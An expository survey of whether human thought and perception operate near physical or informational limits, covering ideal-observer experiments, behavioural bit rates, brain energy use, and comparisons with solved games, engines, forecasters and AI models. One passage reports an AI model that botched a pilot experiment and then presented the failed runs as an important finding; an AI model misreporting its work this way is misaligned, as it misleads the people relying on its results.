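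Another worry is that the animals weren't adding up the evidence at all. An animal that relied on one short burst of clicks could still score well, like the person who ignored touch in the earlier example. Kopec, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *To integrate or not to integrate*, tested for three such shortcuts in more than 35 million trials from 515 rats. Each shortcut would produce a different pattern of mistakes. The team ruled out the burst strategy for 99.8 per cent of the rats and reliance on a single click for all of them. About 11 per cent might have used only part of each trial, but that part was long enough to be nearly equivalent to the whole.

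Old evidence can also mislead if the correct answer may change during a trial. An ideal observer then discounts earlier clicks at a rate that depends on how often the answer changes and how noisy each click is. Earlier work had found that people discount old evidence, but not at the best rate. *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* (Piet, El Hady and Brody, 2018) found that rats did use the best rate, once the calculation included their sensory noise. The rats had far more practice than the people, so these results don't show that rats reason better.

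### Where a judgement loses information

Brunton's experiment can't distinguish a person who mishears a click from one who hears it correctly but adds it up badly, and that distinction matters for the comparison with thought. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes a task that can separate the two kinds of error.

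Participants saw between 2 and 16 "cards", each a striped pattern at some angle, and said which of two or three decks the cards came from. The angles within each deck varied widely, so each card gave only weak evidence. The team considered three possible sources of error:

- If people misread the angles, the errors should match their measured ability to see angles.
- If they weighed or added up the evidence badly, errors should build up with each card, and more so than poor eyesight could explain.
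- If they knew the answer but chose carelessly, the added randomness should be the same for 2 cards as for 16.

The randomness grew with the number of cards, which ruled out careless choice as the main cause. In a test with single cards during the same experiment, people could distinguish angles about 2.4 degrees apart. Poor eyesight would have explained the randomness only if they could barely notice differences of about 20 degrees. The team separated the sources of the excess variability in two experiments, with 22 and 17 people, and attributed 89 and 96 per cent of it to the inference itself.

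In a third experiment, 18 people saw each sequence twice without being told. A fixed bias should lead a person to make the same mistake both times, whereas noise in the calculation may change the answer. By this test, about a third of the shortfall came from stable biases, such as giving too much weight to recent cards, and about two-thirds from unsystematic variation. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, calls such variation in the calculation itself computational noise. A shortcut that a person used on only some trials would look the same in this test.

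People lost about 30 per cent of the information in each card through unsystematic errors of inference, and about 40 per cent through all errors of inference together. Their efficiency, measured by the information they used, was therefore about 60 per cent, which is higher than Barlow's figure for seeing symmetry. The two measures are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that judgement is always much less efficient than perception.

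Drugowitsch and colleagues go further and say that this imprecision limits how accurate human choices under uncertainty can be. In some support of this, the imprecision was similar in both halves of the experiment, and people who were imprecise in one half tended to be imprecise in the other. But none of the three experiments varied the reward for accuracy, and Lee and colleagues' argument about effort applies here too. The limit may hold only for people working about as hard as volunteers usually do.

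Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart report a similar gap in a related experiment, described in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*. In a task where the hidden category could change, participants were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for an ideal observer with the same eyesight.

### Losses in more complicated tasks

In a 2018 review, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected dozens of reports of suboptimal perception. They sorted the causes into mistaken assumptions about noise, mistaken expectations, unusual weighting of penalties, and poor rules for choosing from the evidence. They recommended that researchers stop arguing over whether perception is optimal and build models of what goes wrong. This is good advice for studying perception, but anyone interested in ceilings still needs to know how far performance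 falls short of the ideal.

The shortfall from an ideal observer's performance can grow quickly when there are more than two possible answers. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments of this kind and concluded that most of the sensory information never reaches the stage where people decide. For example, someone who glances at a crowd of coloured dots might remember only that red was the most common. If they are then asked whether blue outnumbered green, they have to guess, even though their eyes may have taken in the answer.

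People also misjudge their own errors. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people to judge the average angle of several striped patterns. When the patterns were faint, people sensibly relied more on the base rate (how often each answer was correct overall). When the patterns were clear but their angles varied widely, averaging was harder, yet people ignored the base rate and were overconfident. The researchers concluded that people allow for noise in what they see but not for the noise that their own averaging adds.

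People allow for faintness when they judge images, but imperfectly. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, a 2025 study of 65 autistic and non-autistic people, found that as contrast fell, both groups placed the dividing line between two categories further from its ideal position, with no significant difference between the groups.

### Everyday predictions and base rates

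Outside the laboratory, people draw on what they already know. Bayesian inference is the rule for combining this knowledge with new evidence, and an ideal observer follows it exactly. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict quantities such as a film's total earnings from the amount it had earned so far.

The best answer depends on how the totals are distributed. Film earnings roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ). If the question could equally well have come at any point in the film's run, the best guess for a film that has earned t so far is

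t × 2^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the best guess is always double the present figure. Doubling would give absurd predictions for life spans, which cluster around a typical value. It would predict that a man of 18 will die at 36 and that a man of 80 will live to 160. The students' typical answers followed the appropriate pattern for each subject and were often close to the ideal prediction.

However, Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the group's median answer with the ideal, so their result doesn't measure any individual's efficiency. In a reply, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that the medians would be much the same if each student knew only two examples of each kind of event. Individual guesses would then be poor, but many of the errors would cancel out. The median guesses may therefore have reflected the distribution of film earnings even if no student knew it.

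People do much worse when a problem gives them the base rate as a number. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will give one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a person with a positive result has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals for this probability. Only 11 gave the right answer, and almost half said 95 per cent.

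The problem contains no noise, so an ideal observer would always be right, and these answers don't seem close to any limit. In 1996 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reworded the problem in terms of numbers of people, and 76 per cent of their Stanford students answered correctly, compared with 12 per cent for the original wording. Later studies have usually found smaller gains. Still, if rewording the problem can help this much, the original failures can't show the limit of what a human brain can do.

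### Whether the shortfalls are optimal after all

Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder have proposed a different standard, resource-rational analysis. The ideal-observer standard leaves out the time and energy a brain needs to compute, so they ask which method best balances good results against the time and energy it takes. Much of what looks like error might then be a sensible way to save both.

Suppose a person faces a series of choices between two options. Each look at the evidence takes one second and points to the better option 70 per cent of the time. Everything else involved in each choice takes ten seconds. The person picks the option that most of the looks point to.

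| Looks before choosing | Chance of being right | Right choices per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 3.6 |
| 11 | 92% | 2.6 |

Taking one look before each choice gives the most correct choices per minute. A person who does this seems careless compared with an ideal observer who takes eleven looks, but taking more looks would mean fewer correct choices in the same time.

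Marcus and Davis (2013) argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that researchers who describe the mind as near-optimal often choose their tasks and assumptions after the fact, so their accounts can be made to fit too many results. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, for example, had no independent statistics on how long callers wait on hold, so they worked backwards from the students' answers to the prior knowledge that would make those answers optimal. That is a reasonable way to learn what people believe, but it can't also test whether they reason well.

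Marcus and Davis also point out that "probabilistic" doesn't mean "optimal". If a person correctly believes that one of two options has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and therefore chooses it 70 per cent of the time, they will be right only 58 per cent of the time. Always choosing it would make them right 70 per cent of the time. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* similarly distinguishes using the right strategy from carrying it out precisely, and counts behaviour as optimal only if it does both.

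The costs of computing are just as open to choice as the priors. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* assumes that precise beliefs are costly to hold. If p is the correct set of probabilities and λ is the price of precision, the best affordable belief q is proportional to

p^(1/(1+λ))

With λ = 1, odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1, so a person who should be 90 per cent sure is only 75 per cent sure. This fits the common finding that people's estimates are less extreme than they should be. But *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* shows that a penalty on believing that the world is unpredictable makes people underestimate rare events instead. Researchers can therefore explain either bias if they are free to choose the penalty after seeing which bias occurs.

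The formula does have the merit of ruling out some answers. In the medical problem, the correct odds of illness are about 1 to 50. A λ of 1 changes them to about 1 to 7, or a 12 per cent chance, and no value of λ can raise the chance above 50 per cent. The common answer of 95 per cent therefore needs another explanation. A model that discounts the base rate and the test result separately can produce it, but needs an additional adjustable number.

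Resource-rational analysis is most convincing when researchers fix in advance how much of a limited resource each mental step uses, for example by measuring how long it takes, and then predict behaviour in a new task. Without such a test, ordinary reasoning errors are not evidence that thought is at a limit. Even a successful test would show only that people make the best use of the computing power they have. It would also imply that a mind that needed fewer resources for each computation should reason better.

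### Signs of a limit in thought

On small, well-defined tasks, human thought shows signs of being fairly close to a hard limit. If people extract about 60 per cent of the information in each of Drugowitsch's cards, no mind or machine could extract more than about 1.7 times as much. In the click task, people's memory for the running total had no measurable noise over a few seconds.

But the tasks set these ceilings. The cards contain so little information that nobody can do very well with them. The medical problem contains everything needed for a perfect answer, yet most of the doctors and students were far from the ceiling. Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that resemble perception, with a few possible answers and evidence that adds up step by step, because those are the tasks they can calculate an ideal score for.

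The ideal-observer method does not work for open-ended thinking. To calculate an ideal observer's score, someone must list the possible answers and their prior probabilities, and nobody can do this for designing a bridge or developing a scientific theory. In mathematics, the problem is instead that the axioms already contain all the information needed for a proof, so an ideal observer with unlimited computing power would prove any provable theorem at once. By that standard, a mathematician who takes ten years has an efficiency of almost zero, and so does every possible physical device. A useful limit on this kind of thinking would have to account for the computation required, so researchers need to know how fast a brain works and how much energy it uses.

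## Measurements of the brain's information rate and energy use

Researchers can measure how much information a person turns into action each second and how much power the brain uses. The information rate is about 10 bits per second, far below any limit set by physics. The brain's power use suggests that neurons are efficient for living cells, although they use millions of times more energy than the theoretical minimum. Neither figure measures how good the brain's methods of reasoning are.

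### How to count the bits in behaviour

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister survey measurements made over most of a century. They estimate that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits.

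In card-memory contests, competitors memorize the order of a shuffled deck. There are 52! possible orders (52 × 51 × 50 and so on down to 1), or about 2²²⁶, so anyone who learns the order has taken in about 226 bits. The record holder in 2018 studied a deck for 12.74 seconds and later recalled it correctly, a rate of about 18 bits per second.

That rate depends on how much time is counted. Recall began five minutes after the competitor first saw the deck, and a competitor who rehearsed during the wait would have done some of the memorizing outside the 12.74 seconds. Dividing by the whole five minutes would give only 0.75 bits per second.

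When some actions are likelier than others, the calculation has to allow for how predictable they are. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist strikes each key, because it makes no difference to the text. In general, they define the information as

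H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For a typist who makes no mistakes the second term is zero, because anyone with the manuscript can predict every keystroke.

Their examples differ by a factor of ten:

| Activity | Bits per second |
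|---|---|
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they count information in different ways. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second at the level of its sounds but only about 13 at the level of its words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that the processes that select what reaches the conscious mind handle 3 to 4 bits per second. They varied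 how unpredictable the stimuli were and how long people saw them, then fitted a model to people's accuracy.

The figure of 10⁹ for the senses comes mainly from the eye. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, which makes 1.6 × 10⁹. The optic nerve carries much less. It has a million fibres, each of which can send about 50 pulses a second at 2 bits per pulse, so its capacity is at most about 10⁸ bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of 10⁷, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. The ratio of 100 million compares the most that the cones could transmit with the information rate of a person's behaviour. If the optic nerve's rate were used instead, the ratio could be a hundred times smaller, which would still leave a factor of a million to explain.

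### What the figure leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they argue that this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But for conscious tasks, he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight".

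Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in the question, estimated the information rate of posture at about 465 bits per second. It counted 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). The calculation treats every joint as independent and every position as unpredictable from the one before, so the true figure must be lower, though nobody has shown how much lower. Ignoring the predictability of English in the same way would raise the estimate for the typist from 10 bits per second to nearly 50.

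Skilled movement adds little to Zheng and Meister's count because they count choices. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The turn takes precise control of many muscles and constant correction by touch, but only the decision to make it counts. Jiang also points out that the measurements do not show whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans that never appears in behaviour.

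Sauerbrei's objection matters little for a comparison with reasoning, since he accepts the estimate for deliberate thought. Jiang's point is more serious. If a chess player thinks for 100 seconds and then picks one of 32 legal moves, the choice is worth 5 bits, a rate of 0.05 bits per second. Another player, who always takes one second to find and make the legal move that comes first in alphabetical order, can produce up to 5 bits per second but will lose nearly every game. Because throughput measures how fast a person makes choices, it can rise when the person thinks less.

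### Physics, architecture or the task

Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is about as much as a whole person produces. The laws of physics therefore don't explain why human output is limited to that rate.

Differences between tasks explain some of the variation, but there also seems to be a real underlying limit. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters instead of English. If their fingers were the bottleneck, they would type both at the same speed, and their rate would rise to 47 bits per second, because a random letter carries 4.7 bits. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long inspecting it beforehand as turning it, which would be odd if the hands were much slower than the mind. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that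 neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

The best remaining candidate explanation for the gap between the senses and behaviour is the way the brain is organised. The retina processes a million parts of an image at once, but a person facing two tasks at once has to delay one, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

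Nobody knows why people can't think about several things at once. A simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions in monkeys, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Psychologists often attribute this limit to a shortage of some central resource, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing proposal for what that resource is. They suggest that many neurons may be needed for switching between tasks. A driver who glances from the road to the mirror to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits of information each time, and rerouting them every few hundred milliseconds could take a lot of circuitry. Experimenters have hardly tested this, because they usually have people and animals repeat one simple task.

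The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested to Scientific American that neural engineering might never overcome the limit. That conclusion is premature while the limit's cause is unknown. If the cause is a bottleneck in the brain's organisation, it would restrict human thinking as it is now, but a different design might not have it.

A low rate of output isn't unique to thought. Zheng and Meister calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second from published measurements of the force with which a tethered fly turned to follow a moving scene. The fly's motion-sensitive neuron H1, which works close to the limit set by its receptors, carries information about the same kind of motion at about a hundred times that rate. The calculation covers only one dimension of flight, and a freely flying insect may have a higher rate. Still, it suggests that an animal can have a nearly optimal sense and use little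 of the information it provides.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information always releases heat. A one-bit memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one of them whatever it held before. The memory then has half as many possible states, and thermodynamics requires its surroundings to become more disordered by at least as much. The minimum heat is

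E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (the Landauer limit) is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, could in principle power 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Erasing 10 bits per second would take 3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts, so thermodynamics can't explain the pace of human behaviour.

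A fairer comparison counts signals inside the brain. The brain has an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the contacts between neurons. If each passes on about one signal per second, 20 watts allows 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, or about 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer bound.

Measurements of metabolism lead to a similar result. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second. One ATP molecule supplies about 20 kT, so the synapse uses 3 to 6 million kT per second. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that a synapse uses about 5 million kT to acquire one bit during learning.

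A synaptic event isn't the same as an erased bit, so the gap between the brain's energy use and the Landauer limit depends on how much computation each event performs. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's computing and communication at only 1.26 times the limit. This estimate assumes that the brain performs about 6 × 10¹⁸ high-precision arithmetic operations per second and that each one erases 128 bits. Every synaptic event would then have to erase between 800,000 and 8 million bits, which is hard to believe because neurons typically transmit about 2 bits per pulse.

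### Why signals between neurons cost so much more

The Landauer bound applies to a device that erases a bit extremely slowly. A faster device loses extra energy to friction or electrical resistance. A useful device also has to keep heat from changing its state. If an energy barrier E separates the two states of a switch, the chance that a thermal jolt is large enough to flip it is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one in two. Reducing it to one in a million takes a barrier of about 14 kT, which is 20 times the bound.

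Reliability of this kind accounts for only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest comes from signalling with ions. Suppose one synaptic event lets 400,000 sodium ions into the receiving cell. The cell's pumps use one ATP molecule to expel three sodium ions, so expelling them all takes about 130,000 ATP molecules, or 2.7 million kT, which is about 4 million times the Landauer bound.

A cell can't use far fewer ions without losing precision, because ions enter through channels that open and close at random. Halving the relative variation in the number of open channels takes four times as many channels and about four times the energy, but adds only about one bit to what the signal can convey. The current must also be large enough to change the voltage of the receiving cell within milliseconds.

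Sending a signal farther along an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, takes more energy. Charging 1 millimetre of an axon 0.3 micrometres wide by a tenth of a volt takes about 6 million ions. The energy is about 16 million times the bound, although one pulse may reach many synapses along the way.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex, about 3.5 watts compared with 0.1. They counted combining the signals that reach a neuron as computation, and sending pulses along axons and releasing chemical transmitters as communication. Computers also use more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an example from a review of chip design in which fetching two numbers from memory uses roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding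 them. A lower bound on the energy needed to erase a bit therefore has little bearing on the energy used to move information, which is the largest share in both the cortex and computers.

Any fast and reliable device has to use far more energy than the Landauer bound, but no law of physics requires millions of ions per signal. Part of the gap of seven orders of magnitude is energy that any practical machine would need, and the rest is energy that neurons need because they are cells. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on the Landauer scale as conceptual benchmarks that present hardware is far from reaching. To find out whether neurons are well designed, researchers need to compare them with what cells could realistically do.

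### Whether neurons are near a practical limit

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin has made the strongest case that neurons are near a physical limit. Douglas Fox describes Laughlin's work on ion channels in the Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*. A channel that opens easily saves energy, but heat often opens it by accident. A stiffer channel opens by accident less often but takes more energy to operate. Neurons use large numbers of easily opened channels, so the errors average out.

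This limits how thin an axon can be. In two papers published in 2005 and 2007, Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because they contain so few channels that one channel opening by accident can start a false pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false pulses per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex's grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit".

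Thicker axons carry signals faster and with less noise, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed of its pulses by only about 40 per cent. Making a brain faster by thickening its axons would soon leave it short of energy and space.

Synapses also seem well matched to the energy available. A strong synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, could transmit more information if it produced larger currents. According to *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, its actual currents transmit the most information per unit of energy. A brain with a larger energy supply could use larger currents to transmit more information.

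Laughlin's limit applies only to axons built by cells, and it restricts their size, not what a network of them can compute. Laughlin expects diminishing returns in brain function and doubts that it has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

Fox also reports the biologist Gerhard Roth's argument that evolution may have produced the best neural design, because the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals. But the similarity could also mean that different lineages reached the same local optimum, or built on parts inherited from a common ancestor. Fox quotes another biologist who compares evolution to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts.

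In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues that a practical computer needs fast, reliable bits and wires to move them, and that the brain is highly efficient by this standard. He infers that machines with general intelligence will use computing power and data much as brains do, and will resemble simulated humans more than most people expect.

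Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* mostly disputed the inference. One compared brains to birds, which fly a long way per calorie, but an aeroplane can beat any bird from New York to London by burning far more fuel. A related reply was that energy is cheap, so even $2,000 a year for each artificial agent would be trivial. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this buys a continuous supply of about 2.3 kilowatts, more than 100 times the power of a brain. These objections hold even if Cannell is right about the hardware, because energy efficiency limits performance only when the energy supply is fixed.

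*More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, and notes that some chips using low-precision numbers approach or exceed the lower figure. This comparison may overstate the chips' efficiency, since an operation on a chip is not equivalent to a synaptic event and the figures don't establish how much energy a whole system uses to move data. Still, it makes it hard to argue that neurons are close to the best energy efficiency any material allows.

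### Efficient parts and efficient methods

The energy a machine uses on a problem is the energy per step multiplied by the number of steps. What is known about axons and synapses concerns the energy per step. A person who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time needs 999 additions, while the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives the same answer in three operations. Even on a calculator that wasted no energy in any step, the first method would take 333 times as many operations as the formula.

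Human performance also depends on learned methods. Memory champions imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and place the items they want to remember along the route. Zheng and Meister see this as a way to adapt an unnatural task to a brain that evolved for navigation. Xie and Alanwar describe research on speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers. Pirahã speakers can match even large sets of objects one to one, but they make mistakes when they have to remember the quantity. Number words probably help the same brain remember exact quantities, though other differences in experience may also contribute.

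Mathematical notation saves even more work. Xie and Alanwar report that in a large library of computer-checked mathematics, replacing every term in a definition with that term's definition makes the text grow exponentially with the number of layers. The version that mathematicians write stays about the same length, because each new term stands for everything beneath it. At a few tens of bits per second, nobody could read or reason with the expanded version of a deeply layered definition.

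For most problems people think about, nobody knows the smallest number of steps that would solve them. Researchers can estimate how much energy a neuron wastes, but not how much work a better method would save. Number words and notation greatly extended what people could do without changing their neurons. Even if neurons were as good as cells can be, there could still be large improvements of this kind to find.

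## Comparisons with perfect play, with machines and between people

In a few games, computers have worked out the best possible play, so researchers can compare human moves with perfect ones. For other kinds of thinking, a better-performing machine or person can show that typical human performance is below what is possible.

### Games with a known best move

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The best human player, the American mathematician Marion Tinsley, already seemed close to perfect. He lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to Schaeffer's program. Weaker opponents may have failed to punish some of his mistakes, but his record suggests that people can get close to a hard ceiling on an intellectual task if the task is small enough.

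Nobody has solved chess from its starting position, but computers have solved all endings with few pieces. They start from the final positions and work backwards, recording whether each earlier position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these tables to check human moves in positions with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They examined 24.6 million positions from online games between amateurs and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players.

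A player who moved at random would make mistakes in proportion to the share of legal moves that are mistakes. Real players do much better. The team found that a simple model roughly fits their results. Suppose that a position has n legal moves, of which b are mistakes, and that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given mistake. Then

chance of a mistake = b / (c(n − b) + b)

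The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the strongest players. If 10 of 20 legal moves are mistakes, an amateur goes wrong 10 times in 160, or about 6 per cent of the time. The formula gives these rates for easier and harder positions:

| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Random player | Amateurs | Strongest players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
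| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

Skill may not explain the whole difference, because the amateurs in the analysis of time and skill had only three minutes each per game, while tournament players usually have much longer. But the amateurs' error rate hardly changed with the time remaining unless they had less than about ten seconds.

Even an error rate of 1 per cent matters in an ending, where a player may have to find 30 good moves in a row. If every position were of medium difficulty and the errors were independent, one of the strongest players, with that error rate, would get through all 30 without a mistake 74 per cent of the time, and an amateur 14 per cent of the time. Human play therefore looks much closer to the ceiling when researchers score single moves than when they score whole endings.

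How often players make mistakes also depends on which positions researchers choose. When 90 per cent of the possible moves were wrong, players rated 2,700, among the best in the world, made mistakes more often than players rated 1,200 did when 30 per cent were wrong. In a few common positions, stronger players even made more mistakes than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues could not explain this as deliberate risk-taking. Perhaps experienced players rely on rules that usually work but fail in those positions.

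Error rates fell as ratings rose, but more slowly among the highest-rated players. This slowing doesn't show that those players were near a human limit, because an error rate that halves at every step, from 8 per cent to 4, 2 and 1, also falls by less each time.

A computer with the tables makes no mistakes, but the tables for seven pieces take up more than 100 terabytes. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, a person would need about 2.5 million years to memorise them. People have to reason about positions that a computer can look up, and nobody knows how few mistakes a reasoner with a human memory could make.

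### Machines that beat the best people

Chess players' strength is usually measured by Elo ratings, which predict the score when two players meet. A player rated D points above an opponent should take this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score 91 per cent. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, in 2014, while the best chess programs are rated above 3,500 on lists based on games between programs. If the two scales were comparable, a program with a 700-point lead would be expected to score about 98 per cent. The scales match only roughly, but the programs are clearly stronger.

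The Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Its developer, DeepMind, rated that version at 3,739. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without studying human games, reached 5,185 on the same scale. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of more than 99.9 per cent against the earlier version. So the version that beat Lee was still far below the best possible play.

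Ratings compare players only with each other, so they can't show how far the best programs are from perfect play.

Machines now do well on problems from current mathematical research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from many branches of mathematics. Probably no single mathematician could match that. The score is close to the maximum, so the test can no longer show how much better a person or machine could be.

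Machines can also be much faster than people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project with the same goal and five years of funding. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because the model could build on a large library of mathematics that people had already formalised.

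### Whether forecasters are near a ceiling

People and machines are almost equally good at forecasting the news. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasting skill has no absolute scale and forecasters can only be compared with each other, because even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on the website Metaculus. The professionals, working as a team, led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the professionals individually outscored every program. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

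Results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, favoured the machines more strongly. On 20 August 2026 a program led the best human by 661 points to 621, according to the standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems went on to take the top two places, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). Luck can decide who wins a single contest, so Wilson's comparison of teams is better evidence of general skill.

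One possible reason for the near-tie is that both sides are approaching the limit of what anyone can predict. Suppose all the available evidence gives an event a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who always says 70 per cent in such cases will have an average squared error of 0.21, and nobody with the same evidence can do better. A forecaster who always says 60 per cent will have an error of 0.22, so even a clear difference in judgement barely changes the score near the ceiling.

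Some evidence from ForecastBench, another test of human and machine forecasters, fits this explanation. *The copier line*, a critique of the test, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market prices they had seen, and that none demonstrably did better. The prices may already have contained nearly all the useful information, and the test may also have had too few questions to detect a small improvement. A tie between people and machines therefore doesn't establish a ceiling.

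### Work that people still do better

Machines do worse at many ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the group's index of AI ability.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led an earlier round of the same tests, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in this round GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In general, the systems did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks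 that required judgement.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems can complete real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began, and on 15.8 per cent in July 2026. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that even a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because each project is fairly self-contained.

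These results show that present machines have weaknesses, but they don't suggest that people are near a ceiling on this work. People were also better than machines at chess in 1980, and that didn't show they were near the ceiling there.

### What a machine's lead proves

A machine that outperforms people at a task proves that physics allows better performance than theirs. A brain running on 20 watts might still be unable to match it, since the machine may have used more energy, practice or memory.

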